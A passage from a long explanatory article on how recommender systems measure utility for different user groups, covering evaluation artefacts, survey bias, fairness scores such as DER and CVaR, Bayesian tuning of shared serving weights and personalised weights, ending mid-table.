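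Part of the effect of usage may come from how NDCG is calculated. The researchers hid 20% of each person's history, so a user with 20 rated films had 4 hidden ones and a user with 100 had 20. If a site listed a catalogue of 1,000 films in random order, the average NDCG would be 0.19 for the first user and 0.35 for the second, because having more hidden films gives more chances of a hit near the top. A group that uses a site less can therefore score lower even if everyone gets random recommendations.

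A more basic problem is that the test treats past behaviour as proof of what people want. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) criticises this assumption in accuracy measures generally. If a system recommends a film that someone would have loved but never came across, the test counts the recommendation as a mistake. The test also usually covers only one model and one outcome, so it cannot detect a gap that comes from the serving weights.

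Researchers often condense such results into a single fairness score. The doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) examined many of these scores and found that their inventors had often not worked out which recommendations would get the best or worst value. Without knowing the achievable range, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 0.9 is good. Some scores cannot be calculated in certain cases because they require dividing by zero. Scores that compare only group averages also miss inequality within a group, such as when half its members get excellent recommendations and the other half get terrible ones.

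### Inferring value from behaviour

In 2021, Milli and colleagues published a model that treats value as psychologists treat intelligence, as something that nobody can observe directly but that affects what people do. The model does not take any behaviour as proof of satisfaction. The researchers tested it on three days of data about Twitter notifications, which invite users to look at a tweet.

The method depends on an *anchor*, a behaviour whose meaning the designers are willing to assume. Here they assumed that people never click "See less often" on a notification they value. A simplified version of the model shows how this helps. Let $V=1$ if the user values the notification, let $A=1$ if the user clicks "See less often", and let $s$ be the chance of that click when the notification is unwanted. Among notifications that led to some behaviour $b$, such as a reply,

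$$\Pr(A=1\mid b)=s\,\Pr(V=0\mid b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(V=1\mid b)=1-\frac{\Pr(A=1\mid b)}{s}$$

Suppose that people click "See less often" on 2% of unwanted notifications and never on ones they value. If they click it on 0.7% of the notifications they open, then 35% of those were unwanted and 65% were valued. If they click it on 0.14% of the notifications they reply to, then 93% of those were valued. These rates are invented, but they give about the same results as the real model, which estimated the probability that a user valued a notification as 65% if they opened it, 77% if they watched a video and 93% if they replied.

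In the real model, $s$ varies between situations. People often click on a notification to find out what it is about, then decide they don't want it. In a version that ignored this, the estimated probability of value after a click was only 32%.

Groups may differ in $s$ too. Suppose one group clicks "See less often" on 1% of unwanted notifications, while the platform assumes 2% for everyone. If the group values 65% of the notifications it opens, the platform will estimate 82.5%, so the group will seem better served than it is because its members complain less.

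Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that could show whether such a measure is valid:

- whether the recorded behaviours cover what matters to people;
- whether people behave as they do for the reasons designers suppose;
- whether the results fit expectations, such as a reply indicating more value than a click;
- whether the measure agrees with others, such as survey answers;
- whether users benefit when the platform acts on it.

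They tested only whether the results fit expectations, and only for all users together. To compare groups, a company would have to run these checks separately for each group. For instance, some people like a tweet only to bookmark it or end a conversation. If one group does this more often, its likes indicate less value.

### What news readers say, see and click

A company can also compare users' behaviour with their stated interests. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, did this for 1,583 user profiles on a mobile news app, with data from January to June 2026. Of the users whose stated interests Park could compare with their clicks, 77% clicked most on a category that was among those interests. Chance alone would give 55% to 62%.

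Clicks were also weak evidence about the recommender. When the app had logged a recommendation list for the day, 11.3% of clicks were on articles in that list, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. About 65% of all clicks came through headline sections, so an evaluation of this app's personalised recommendations based on clicks would mostly measure its headlines.

Park compared each user's stated interests with the three categories the user clicked on most, or with all of the user's clicked categories if there were fewer than three. The overlap is the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in either, and the mismatch is 1 minus the overlap. Park then tested whether a model could predict which users had a mismatch above the median. The scores in the table are the probability that the model gives a random high-mismatch user a higher prediction than a random low-mismatch user,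 so 0.5 is chance.

| Test | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| All eligible users, same six months | 0.859 |
| Users with at least 5 clicks | 0.698 |
| Users with at least 10 clicks | 0.707 |
| April–June mismatch, predicted from January–March behaviour | 0.731 |

Park warns that the best score is misleading because the model used features of people's interest profiles that are close to what it was predicting. The app also kept only the latest version of each profile, so even the last test is not a true forecast. Park regards the model as a way to diagnose mismatches, not a tool for targeting users.

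The scores also fall because people with few clicks are easy to classify. Users in the top third for mismatch had a median of 2 clicks, compared with 8 in the bottom third. Two clicks can cover at most two categories, so someone with five stated interests cannot have an overlap above 2/5, however well the app serves them. With clicks in three categories, the maximum is 3/5. Park did not compare demographic groups, but a group that used the app less would show a larger mismatch for this reason alone.

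An auditor could draw the same number of clicks from each person before comparing groups, since unequal amounts of data can distort the comparison. In Park's study, recommended articles seemed much more varied than the articles people clicked on, with an average difference of 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Park drew only as many recommendations as each user had clicks, the difference fell to 0.032 among users with at least five clicks.

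### Who answers surveys

Surveys can reach people who read without clicking, which is one reason *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) gives for including them in a research platform for news recommenders. But few of that platform's users answered its weekly surveys, despite efforts to keep them short. In *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), about 0.6% of people responded to a survey inside an online product. Both the response rate and the answers varied between groups, such as job seekers and other users. The sample also overrepresented active users, who were more likely to be on the site when the survey appeared.

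If $r$ is the response rate, $m_R$ the average answer of those who respond and $m_N$ the average that the others would have given, then

$$\text{error in the survey's average}=(1-r)(m_R-m_N)$$

At a response rate of 0.6%, the error is 99.4% of the difference between people who answer and people who don't, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

This error can create a gap in measured utility between groups that are equally satisfied. *Gender rating gap in online review* (Bayerl, 2024) analysed 1.2 billion observations from five review platforms and found that women's average ratings were higher than men's, although the study suggests that their real attitudes generally do not differ. *Women are less prone to share their dissatisfaction online than men*, a summary of the research by Bayerl's university, Erasmus School of Economics, explains that satisfied women and men are equally likely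 to leave a review, but dissatisfied women are less likely to do so than dissatisfied men, partly because they fear a negative reaction.

Suppose that 60% of women and 60% of men are satisfied with a feed, but dissatisfied women are half as likely as everyone else to answer a survey. The survey will find that 75% of women and 60% of men are satisfied. The real effect could be much smaller in a private survey, since Bayerl studied public reviews.

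Platforms can correct for some differences in who answers surveys. *USM* (2024), a paper on surveys in a video recommender, trains a model to predict whether each user will submit an answer, then gives more weight to answers from users who were unlikely to submit one. If heavy users answer 2% of surveys and light users 0.5%, each light user's answer counts four times as much. This works only if the model can predict who is unlikely to answer. If dissatisfied women answer less often than satisfied women but look the same in the data, the weighting cannot correct for the difference.

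Among people who do answer, one group may save the top mark for something exceptional, while another gives it to anything satisfactory. The gender gap in reviews is not good evidence of this, since it seems to come from differences in who leaves a review. But even if everyone used a five-point scale alike, averaging their ratings would mean treating each step as equally large. If half of one group gives a 2 and half a 5, its average is 3.5, lower than that of a group whose members all give a 4. If the step from 4 to 5 is worth four times as much as the others, a 5 should count as 8, and the first group's average becomes 5, higher than the second group's 4.

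Asking each person to compare two feeds avoids both problems with the scale, because a harsh rater and a generous one can each say which feed they prefer. The answers show which feed suits more people in each group, but not how much better it is for them.

### Putting two groups on one scale

Doubling a group's true weights changes its utility but not its choices, so no amount of choice data can show how much utility one group gets compared with another. Measuring one group's utility in a different unit can even reverse which group appears to get more.

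On the job site, an application is worth a quarter of a click to the larger group and four clicks to the smaller group. In the earlier calculations, each group's weights add up to 1. We could equally measure utility in clicks or in applications. The table shows the results when jobs A and B are available and everyone sees job A.

| Unit | Larger group's utility | Smaller group's utility | Gap | Smaller group's utility as a share of its best |
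|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |
| One click | 0.625 | 1.00 | −0.375 | 67% |
| One application | 2.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 67% |

The smaller group is better off if we measure utility in clicks. Any score of how evenly utility is spread over groups, such as Deviation from Equal Representation (DER), also depends on how we measure utility.

One solution is to divide each group's utility by the highest utility that group could get, as in the last column. This ratio is the same whatever unit utility is measured in, but it depends on what counts as zero. If leaving the site would be worth 0.10 to the smaller group in the first row, job A adds 0.10 and job B would add 0.20, so the group gets half of the possible benefit rather than two-thirds. Relative shortfalls also don't reflect how much is at stake, so losing a third of a casual user's enjoyment counts the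 same as losing a third of a job seeker's prospects.

Another solution is to choose the scale by convention. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 assumes that a click and an application together are worth the same to everyone. Setting each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0 assumes that everyone has the same amount to gain. A job site could instead use a unit with a meaning outside the site, such as weeks of unemployment avoided. Money is another possible unit, but what people would pay for a better feed depends on how rich they are.

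Choosing how to measure utility across groups is an ethical decision as well as a technical one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses formulas that combine everyone's preferences into a single measure of social welfare, and concludes that designers who use them must still make consequential choices about values. It also warns that people may misrepresent their preferences to get better recommendations. If a site let users report how strongly they felt, those who exaggerated would count for more.

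### Would users prefer another group's recommendations?

The third solution is envy-freeness, the test that Do and colleagues proposed. If $u^m(\pi^n)$ is the utility that user $m$ would get from user $n$'s recommendations, a system passes, with a tolerance of $\epsilon$, when every pair of users satisfies

$$u^m(\pi^n)\le u^m(\pi^m)+\epsilon$$

Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes both sides of the comparison, so it cannot create envy if the tolerance is zero.

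To test this, the company sometimes shows a user what it would have recommended to someone else in the same situation, and records how the user responds. An algorithm chooses whose recommendations to try next, and shows the user their own often enough to keep their average utility during the audit above a set share of its usual level, say 95%. The test stops once there is enough evidence that the user would prefer someone else's recommendations, or that nobody else's are better by more than the tolerance.

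Comparing every user with every other would take far too long on a large site, so the experiments used a looser standard. A system passed if, for at least 90% of users, no more than 10% of other users' recommendations would give them over 0.05 more utility than their own. Certifying this with 95% confidence required testing 41 users, each with the recommendations of 75 others, regardless of how many people used the site.

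They also compared envy-freeness with equal utility, using simulated preferences based on Last.fm and MovieLens data. On Last.fm, pushing the system towards equal utility lowered total utility by 10% and left 61% of users preferring somebody else's recommendations by more than 0.05. On MovieLens, the figures were 5% and 13%. Nobody was envious when each user got their own best recommendations.

When the simulated recommender used a single pattern to describe everyone's tastes, all users saw the same items and, as with job A, nobody envied anyone. Envy appeared when the recommender used a few patterns and faded when it used many. An auditor who measured only envy would have rated the recommender with no personalisation above one with a little.

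A version for groups tests whether members of one group would on average do better with recommendations drawn at random from another group's than from their own group's. It works well only if each group's members have similar tastes and get similar recommendations. In a group that is half jazz fans and half metal fans, a random member's recommendations are wrong for half the others, so another group's mainstream pop could seem preferable even if every fan already gets the right music.

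Finally, testing for envy-freeness doesn't require comparing utility between people, but it still requires measuring each person's utility. The researchers could do this because they knew their simulated users' preferences. A company that used clicks instead would learn whose recommendations get people to click, which brings back the problem of impulsive users who watch more of what they later regret.

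### Is getting what you want the same as being better off?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, object to the idea behind all these measures. They argue that recommender researchers justify their work by claiming to satisfy people's preferences, as if that were the same as providing welfare, yet the research "lacks a coherent conceptualization of the relationship between preference, choice, and welfare". In their view, most of it has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare and relies on economic ideas that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

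The objection applies to true preference weights as well as to clicks. Suppose someone values celebrity gossip highly at midnight and hardly at all the next morning. Hsu and colleagues' definition of utility requires one set of weights but gives no rule for choosing between the midnight weights and the morning ones. If recommendations also shape tastes, a site could reduce a group's utility shortfall by getting the group's members to like what the site already shows them.

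One reply is that preferences only need to be evidence of welfare. People usually know more about what is good for them than a platform does, so a group that consistently prefers a different feed to the one it gets is probably badly served, even if some of its members are mistaken. On this view, the evidence is weaker when people know less about an option, such as a job they have never tried.

Another reply is to count only the preferences that people would have on careful reflection, as Agan and colleagues do. This favours the morning reader, but someone must then decide which choices are mistakes. There also isn't always a settled answer, since a person may reflect carefully twice and reach different conclusions.

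A third possibility is to stop using preferences as the standard. Tech Policy Press' *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design* recommends the approach of the economist Amartya Sen. Sen criticised defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences and proposed judging people's situations by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are really able to do and be. *From Engagement to Empowerment*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that this approach could unify work on fairness, diversity and transparency in recommenders, especially those that affect access to jobs and education.

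Measuring capabilities has an advantage when comparing groups, because people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. If women on a job site had seen only adverts for poorly paid jobs for years, they might say in a survey that they were satisfied. Comparing the jobs they could get with the jobs they heard about would still reveal the shortfall. The disadvantage is that somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. This is easier for jobs, where most people would agree that pay and security matter, than for films, where viewers' tastes are almost the only guide.

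## Choosing shared weights that do less harm to the smaller group

Suppose a job site has chosen a way to measure each group's utility. It can use these measurements to select its weights even if it keeps one set for everyone, as most platforms do, partly for legal reasons.

### Tuning weights on live users

Engineers have to find good weights by trying them. A single A/B test may take weeks, and even three weights allow far too many combinations to test them all. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests by repeating four steps:

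1. Engineers pick several settings of the weights and serve a random set of users with each.
2. They record the average result for each setting, such as applications per user.
3. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the average at every untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is.
4. A formula picks the settings most worth testing next.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar weights give similar results. In a common version, the correlation between the results at click weights $w$ and $w'$ is

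$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w-w'}{\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

where the model estimates $\ell$ from the data. If $\ell$ is 0.2, a test at a click weight of 0.3 is very informative about 0.4 (a correlation of 0.88) and almost useless for 0.9 (0.01). Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, find that this assumption suits online platforms, because each result is an average over possibly millions of users and so changes gradually with the weights.

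The usual formula for choosing the next test is *expected improvement*:

$$\text{EI}_n(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_n\big[\max\big(f(\alpha)-f_n^*,\,0\big)\big]$$

Here $f(\alpha)$ is the unknown average at weights $\alpha$, $f_n^*$ is the best average after $n$ tests, and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the model's expectation given those tests. Suppose the best average so far is 0.44. One untested setting would certainly give 0.45, so its expected improvement is 0.01. Another setting is equally likely to give 0.38 or 0.48. Its expected result is 0.43, but its expected improvement is half of 0.04, or 0.02, so the engineers test it first. If it gives 0.38, they keep the old weights, and only the users in the test are worse off.

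Facebook was tuning its News Feed this way by 2019. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, give the example of a team that wants to maximise a measure of "meaningful interactions" while limiting the effect on other outcomes. They also replayed past visits in a simulator with different weights, and the results correlated with those of live tests but were too biased to replace them. According to Feng and colleagues, Google, LinkedIn, Lyft and Pinterest also use Bayesian optimisation to tune their systems. Teams usually have time for only two to four rounds of tests, often with 8 to 64 settings in each.

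Much tuning is still manual. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, reports that changing the weights often takes weeks or months. Companies also tend to keep the old weights after updating the prediction models, although those weights may no longer suit the new models.

Google has begun using AI agents to choose settings for Google Discover, its feed of articles and videos. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes settings, another rejects weak proposals and a third runs the live tests. The agents try to raise the company's main metrics while keeping secondary ones above a minimum. This objective has no term for how any particular group of users fares.

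### Why the best average favours the majority

In the example of jobs A and B, the site shows everyone job A if the click weight is above 0.4 and job B otherwise. The average utility is 0.44 with job A and 0.30 with job B. Suppose engineers test click weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They get averages of 0.30, 0.44 and 0.44, so the model predicts poor results around 0.2 and the next tests use higher weights. The search settles on weights that suit the larger group and stops collecting data about weights that would suit the smaller one. Hsu and colleagues found that off-the-shelf Bayesian optimisation tended to tailor weights to the majority in this way.

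Short tests can bias the result further. Feng and colleagues note that active users are more likely to enter a test early, so the first few days overrepresent them. Early results can also be misleading for everyone. In one test at Meta, the best setting on the first day was no longer the best a week later.

Tuning shared weights can also harm a small group by accident. Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) observe in *BONSAI* that Bayesian optimisation often pushes parameters with little effect on the objective to the end of their permitted range. If a weight matters to only 2% of users, a change that lowers utility by 0.10 for each of them lowers the average by 0.002, which a noisy test may not detect. Their method returns a parameter to its existing value unless changing it improves the objective enough. This would protect the 2% from an accidental change, but it would also preserve an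 existing weight that served them badly.

Moving the weights slightly towards the smaller group can be cheap, however. If average utility changes smoothly with the click weight $w$, its slope is zero at the best average:

$$0.8\,U_L'(w)+0.2\,U_S'(w)=0$$

where $U_L'$ and $U_S'$ are the slopes of the larger and smaller groups' utilities. If the groups disagree about which way to move, a small step that costs each member of the larger group 0.001 gains each member of the smaller group about 0.004, and the average hardly changes. The exchange gets less favourable as the weights move further. With only jobs A and B, no such step exists, because nothing changes until the site switches jobs. On a site with millions of visits and many adverts, each small step changes the top advert for a few users.

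### Deviation from Equal Representation

To find weights that treat groups more equally, a search needs a measure of equality. Hsu and colleagues use Deviation from Equal Representation (DER), which comes from Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*. If $\mu_i$ is the average utility of group $i$ and there are $k$ groups,

$$D=1-\frac{k}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j\mu_j}-\frac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

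The term in brackets is the difference between a group's share of the summed averages and an equal share. Hsu and colleagues write that equal averages score 0, but their formula gives 1. Their statement is true of the original version, in which 0 means equality and 1 means that one group gets everything. They explain in a footnote that they reversed the scale so that higher scores are better.

With two groups, the formula simplifies to

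$$D=1-\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\mu_1+\mu_2}\right)^2$$

When everyone sees job A, for example, DER is $1-(0.30/0.70)^2$, or about 0.82.

| What the site shows | Larger group | Smaller group | Average utility | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A to everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Job B to everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Each group its best job | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Shared weights cannot produce the result in the last row, but that result shows why a company should not maximise DER alone. Switching from each group's best job to job B for everyone would be levelling down, yet DER would rise from 0.94 to 1. DER would also be 1 if both groups got a utility of 0.01.

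DER has two other weaknesses as a target. Changing the unit of utility can reverse its ranking of two options. If one click is worth 1 to everybody, DER is 0.95 for job A and 0.64 for job B, so job A looks like the more equal choice. DER also barely changes when one group among many is badly served. If nine groups do equally well and a tenth gets nothing, DER is still 0.99.

Friedberg and colleagues designed DER to flag A/B tests that deserve a closer look at LinkedIn, which was running hundreds a day. They warn that parity is not the same as fairness, since groups may have different preferences. An earlier LinkedIn project, *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), checked every experiment from the previous year in a similar way, using the Atkinson index, an economic measure of inequality. DER can rise because one group has gained or merely because another has lost. An analyst who investigates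 a flagged test can see which happened, but an optimiser that maximises DER does not distinguish between the two.

### Searching for the best trade-offs

Hsu and colleagues therefore look for weights that do well on both average utility and DER. They considered setting a minimum for DER and multiplying each setting's expected improvement by the probability that it meets the minimum. They rejected this because the multiplication assumes that DER and average utility are independent, although both depend on the same group averages, and because the minimum is hard to choose. In the two-job example, a minimum of 0.80 would leave everyone with job A, while 0.85 would force the site to show job B.

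They instead search for the *Pareto frontier*, the settings that no other setting matches on both measures and beats on at least one. Their method, *expected hypervolume improvement*, measures how much a new test is likely to extend this frontier:

1. Plot each tested setting as a point, with average utility on one axis and DER on the other.
2. Choose a reference point that is poor on both measures, and draw a rectangle from it to each tested point. The total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once, is the hypervolume.
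3. For each untested setting, use the model's predictions to work out how much area each possible result would add, and average these amounts.
4. Test the setting with the highest average.

With a reference point of zero on both measures, jobs A and B together cover an area of 0.414. Suppose that, with more adverts available, some other weights would give an average utility of 0.40 and a DER of 0.92. This point would add about 0.010 to the area. A point at 0.42 and 0.80 would add nothing, because job A does better on both measures. If the model assigned equal probability to these two results for a setting, the setting's expected hypervolume improvement would be 0.005.

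The reference point affects how much the search favours equality. With a reference point of zero, a point with an average utility of 0.46 and a DER of 0.80 would add 0.016, more than the balanced point at 0.40 and 0.92 would. With a reference point of 0.25 and 0.75, the first point would add only 0.001, while the balanced point would add 0.010.

Hsu and colleagues also favour equality when choosing which settings to test. Their algorithm proposes ten settings at a time, and they test the one with the highest expected DER. They found that this worked better than picking the one with the highest expected utility or picking one at random.

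Searching for trade-offs does not fully solve levelling down. Giving each group its best job and showing everyone job B would both be on the frontier, because the first has the higher average and the second has the higher DER. A company could avoid this by using the two groups' utilities as the axes instead. Showing everyone job B would then no longer be on the frontier, because it leaves the larger group worse off and the smaller group no better off than giving each group its best job. But every extra group adds a dimension, which makes the hypervolume harder to calculate.

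Someone still has to choose a point on the frontier. At Pinterest, Zhou and colleagues plot the available trade-offs between two kinds of engagement, saving images and viewing related ones, and let decision-makers choose one. A similar chart with one group's utility on each axis would show managers how much the larger group would lose for each gain to the smaller one.

### Four experiments with simulated preferences

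Hsu and colleagues tested their method on film ratings from MovieLens, clothing purchases from ModCloth, electronics purchases and one artificial dataset. In each, one group made up 80% of users and the other 20%. The prediction models were about equally accurate for both groups. Their AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, differed between groups by at most 0.018, so any large gap in utility would have to come mainly from the weights.

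In each round, the simulation drew a batch of users, retrieved 20 items for each user, and showed the item that scored highest under the weights being tested. It then calculated utility from the recorded outcomes and the true preference weights the researchers had assigned to each group. The researchers compared their method with random weights and with ordinary Bayesian optimisation of average utility, running 20 trials of 20 rounds for each method.

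Their method had significantly better DER than both alternatives on all four datasets, and usually found the most points on the overall frontier. On Electronics, its average utility was slightly lower than that of random weights, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation also did worse than random. Utility and DER hardly changed with the weights on that dataset, so almost any weights did about as well. On ModCloth, the trade-off was much sharper, because the weights with the best DER were at the opposite extreme from those with the best average utility.

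The higher DER is unsurprising, since neither alternative was designed to improve it. A harder test would compare the method with simpler ways of helping the smaller group, such as giving its utility extra weight in the average.

The experiments also provide no evidence about how real groups' preferences differ. On MovieLens, Hsu and colleagues scrambled the gender labels to make the groups behave alike, as their theory assumes, so neither group represents real women or men. They reversed an outcome in the Electronics data, so users in that simulation gained utility from products that were not rated highly.

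A real company also wouldn't know the true weights that the simulation used to calculate utility. If the job site calculated DER from clicks and applications on job A, it would get a perfect score of 1, because both groups behave identically. Hsu and colleagues suggest using later outcomes, such as confirmed hires or the number of visits per group. These would reveal the gap only if poorer recommendations led to fewer hires or visits.

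### Protecting the worst-served groups

Another approach is to choose weights by how the worst-served groups fare, instead of how equal all groups are. *Equity by Design?* tests an objective of this kind, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), in simulated marketplaces. A group's loss $L_g$ is the average share of the best possible relevance that its members miss. With $G$ groups, CVaR is

$$\min_{\tau\ge 0}\;\left[\tau+\frac{1}{(1-\beta)G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max(L_g-\tau,\,0)\right]$$

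Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss among the worst-served fraction $1-\beta$ of groups. Suppose five groups have losses of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If $\beta$ is 0, CVaR is the average over all five groups, 16%. If $\beta$ is 0.6, it is the average of the two largest losses, 30%, and if $\beta$ is 0.8, it is the largest loss, 40%. A company can therefore raise $\beta$ to concentrate more on the groups that do worst.

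The study grouped users by taste, such as the film genres they preferred. When the system maximised either the average user's utility or the worst-off user's, disadvantaged groups got recommendations 20–40% less relevant than advantaged groups did. Minimising CVaR narrowed the differences without much loss to other groups. Maximising the worst-off user's utility did not, possibly because one person with very unusual tastes can determine the minimum, so helping the rest of a badly served group doesn't raise it.

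These simulations differ from the problem of shared weights because the system chose items for each user directly, and the losses came from guaranteeing every seller some exposure. Without that guarantee, every user would have got their best matches. The relevance scores were also the recommender's own predictions, which can hide a group's losses. Still, a company could choose shared weights by using Bayesian optimisation to lower CVaR.

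It would first have to decide what counts as being badly served:

| Objective | Job A for everyone | Job B for everyone | Better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 0.44 | 0.30 | A |
| Highest DER | 0.82 | 1 | B |
| Highest DER, with utility measured in clicks | 0.95 | 0.64 | A |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
| Smallest loss for the group that loses most | 33% | 40% | A |

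The methods in the last two rows both protect the worst-served group, but they identify it differently. It is the smaller group when everyone sees job A if we measure by utility, and the larger group when everyone sees job B if we measure by relative loss. Relative loss avoids the problem of units but doesn't account for how much is at stake for each group.

### Obstacles inside companies

Companies could have used several of these methods for years. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people who built recommenders at seven large technology companies how they approached fairness in practice. Each company served more than a billion customers a year. The interviews took place in 2022 and covered fairness to sellers and creators as well as users.

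Lack of time was the most consistent obstacle. All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and more than half of it on building and checking models. One said that improving "important" metrics had more impact from the company's point of view. The group also tended to write new fairness measures for each project, typically more than five, partly because colleagues had not documented the old ones well enough to reuse.

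Some practitioners feared that applying published fairness methods would make a live product worse. One engineer said, "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster." Bayesian optimisation reduces this risk by testing weights on a limited set of users first, but some of those users still get poor recommendations.

Another problem was the number of groups, and two participants spoke of having thousands to consider. If a test serves a million users and divides them into a thousand equal groups, the uncertainty in each group's average is about 32 times that in the overall average. Checking so many groups also produces false alarms. To limit them, Friedberg and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, but with 10,000 comparisons an effect then needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less to count as significant. They also use an algorithm that searches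 users' characteristics for groups that respond differently to a change, including groups nobody had thought to check. It often finds none, because such differences are hard to detect.

Fairness teams usually joined only once a model was in live testing, and most of the engineers could decide whether to follow their advice. Legal teams were involved from the start and gave clear instructions, which the engineers appreciated. A fairness team's late arrival matters less for serving weights than for prediction models, because companies tune weights in live tests anyway and can change them without retraining.

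The harder problem is deciding whose interests should give way. One engineer told Yan and colleagues that there was no convincing standard procedure for such decisions, and another said that trade-offs between groups of users were hard to make. Automated tuning could reduce the work. The tuning agents that Wu and colleagues describe already keep secondary metrics above a minimum, and a company could add each group's utility to those metrics. But somebody would still have to choose the groups and decide how to measure their utility and how low it may fall.

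## Giving different people different weights

No choice of shared weights removes the shortfall when groups want different adverts and the site scores adverts only on clicks and applications. With jobs A and B, any click weight above 0.4 gives the smaller group the wrong job, and any lower weight gives the larger group the wrong one. If job C is also available, separate weights would raise the smaller group's utility from the 0.20 it gets from job A to 0.50, without lowering the larger group's. The site would have to rank adverts differently for different people, which it could do based on their demographic group, their behaviour or what they tell it.

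### Separate weights for women and men

Demographic weights help only if people in the same demographic group want similar things. Suppose that 60% of women on the site need work soon and the other 40% are browsing, with the same true weights as before, and that only jobs A and B are available. The average woman's weight on a click is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is above 0.4. Even with separate weights for women, the site would still rank job A first, although most women would be better off with job B. It would show women job B only if more than two thirds of them needed work, and the utility of the women who were browsing would then drop from 0.50 to 0.30.

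The concerns about disparate treatment that Hsu and colleagues mention are a bigger obstacle. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies from discriminating against people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act impose similar rules on housing and lending.

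A company cannot easily defend separate weights by showing that they are right on average. In the Manhart case of 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make female employees pay more into a pension fund than men, although women live longer on average and so draw more from it. The Court objected that many women do not outlive the average man. Separate weights for women would rest on the same kind of generalisation, and 40% of the women in the example do not fit it. It is less certain how these laws apply to a website that only decides the order of adverts, but a company has little reason to risk being the test case. A film service faces less legal risk, because these three laws do not cover film recommendations.

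The site could instead ask users whether they need work soon and set each user's weights based on their answer. Suppose 20% of men need work soon and everyone answers truthfully.

| How the site sets the weights | Women's average utility | Men's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| One set for everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| One set for women, another for men | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| By whether the person needs work soon | 0.38 | 0.46 |

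Women gain more than men because more of them had been shown the wrong advert, and the site never uses anyone's sex. The company's reason for choosing the question would still matter, because a question designed to separate women from men would probably raise the same legal problem as using sex directly.

### Weights learned from each person's behaviour

Individual weights go further and do not depend on finding the right question. Zhou and colleagues describe a framework that Pinterest's engineers built for personalising weights. But the site still has to learn the weights. Both groups behave alike when they see job A, so the site cannot learn from their behaviour how much they value a click. The company needs some other sign of success, and the one it usually has is engagement.

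Individual weights chosen by engagement can be worse than shared ones. On the video site with steady and impulsive viewers, the lively feed lengthened steady viewers' sessions by a quarter of a video and impulsive viewers' sessions by three videos. Suppose lively videos cost the company more, so it shows them only to people who will watch at least one extra video per session. Only the impulsive viewers would then get the lively feed, and they are the viewers it harms.

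| Who gets the lively feed | Steady viewers' utility | Impulsive viewers' utility | Average (80% steady) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Everybody | 5.75 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Those who watch much more of it | 5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Those who are better off with it | 5.75 | 5 | 5.6 |

Personalising by viewing time gives every user the worse of the two feeds. It would look like a success in the company's data, because impulsive viewers respond strongly to the lively feed and steady viewers hardly respond.

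Even a good measure takes time to learn from. Systems often start with the average user's weights and move towards the individual's as data arrives. If the site treats the average as equivalent to 20 visits' worth of evidence, its click weight for a job seeker after $n$ visits is

$$w_n=\frac{20}{n+20}\times 0.68+\frac{n}{n+20}\times 0.2$$

Even if each visit revealed the job seeker's true weight of 0.2 without noise, the site's estimate would fall below 0.4 only after more than 28 visits, and the site would show job A first until then. Someone in the larger group sees the right job on their first visit. A person who needs work soon may give up on the site before the ranking changes.

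### Training on survey answers

Some companies now survey a sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Facebook asks randomly chosen users to rate on a five-point scale how closely a video fits what they are interested in. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the resulting model helps the company show more niche, high-quality videos and has increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

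Similarly, YouTube's *Recommendations* lists satisfaction surveys among the feedback its system uses, along with viewing, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. In 2025, Search Engine Journal quoted YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying the company wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". Neither company's account gives the weight of predicted survey answers relative to predicted clicks and viewing time.

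Survey answers can let the same set of weights serve two groups well, because the predicted answers differ between people. Suppose that the job site predicts the probability that each user would call an advert useful, and that this probability equals the user's utility. The site gives clicks and applications a weight of 1 each, and a "useful" answer a weight of 2.

| | Score of job A | Score of job B | Job shown |
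|---|---|---|---|
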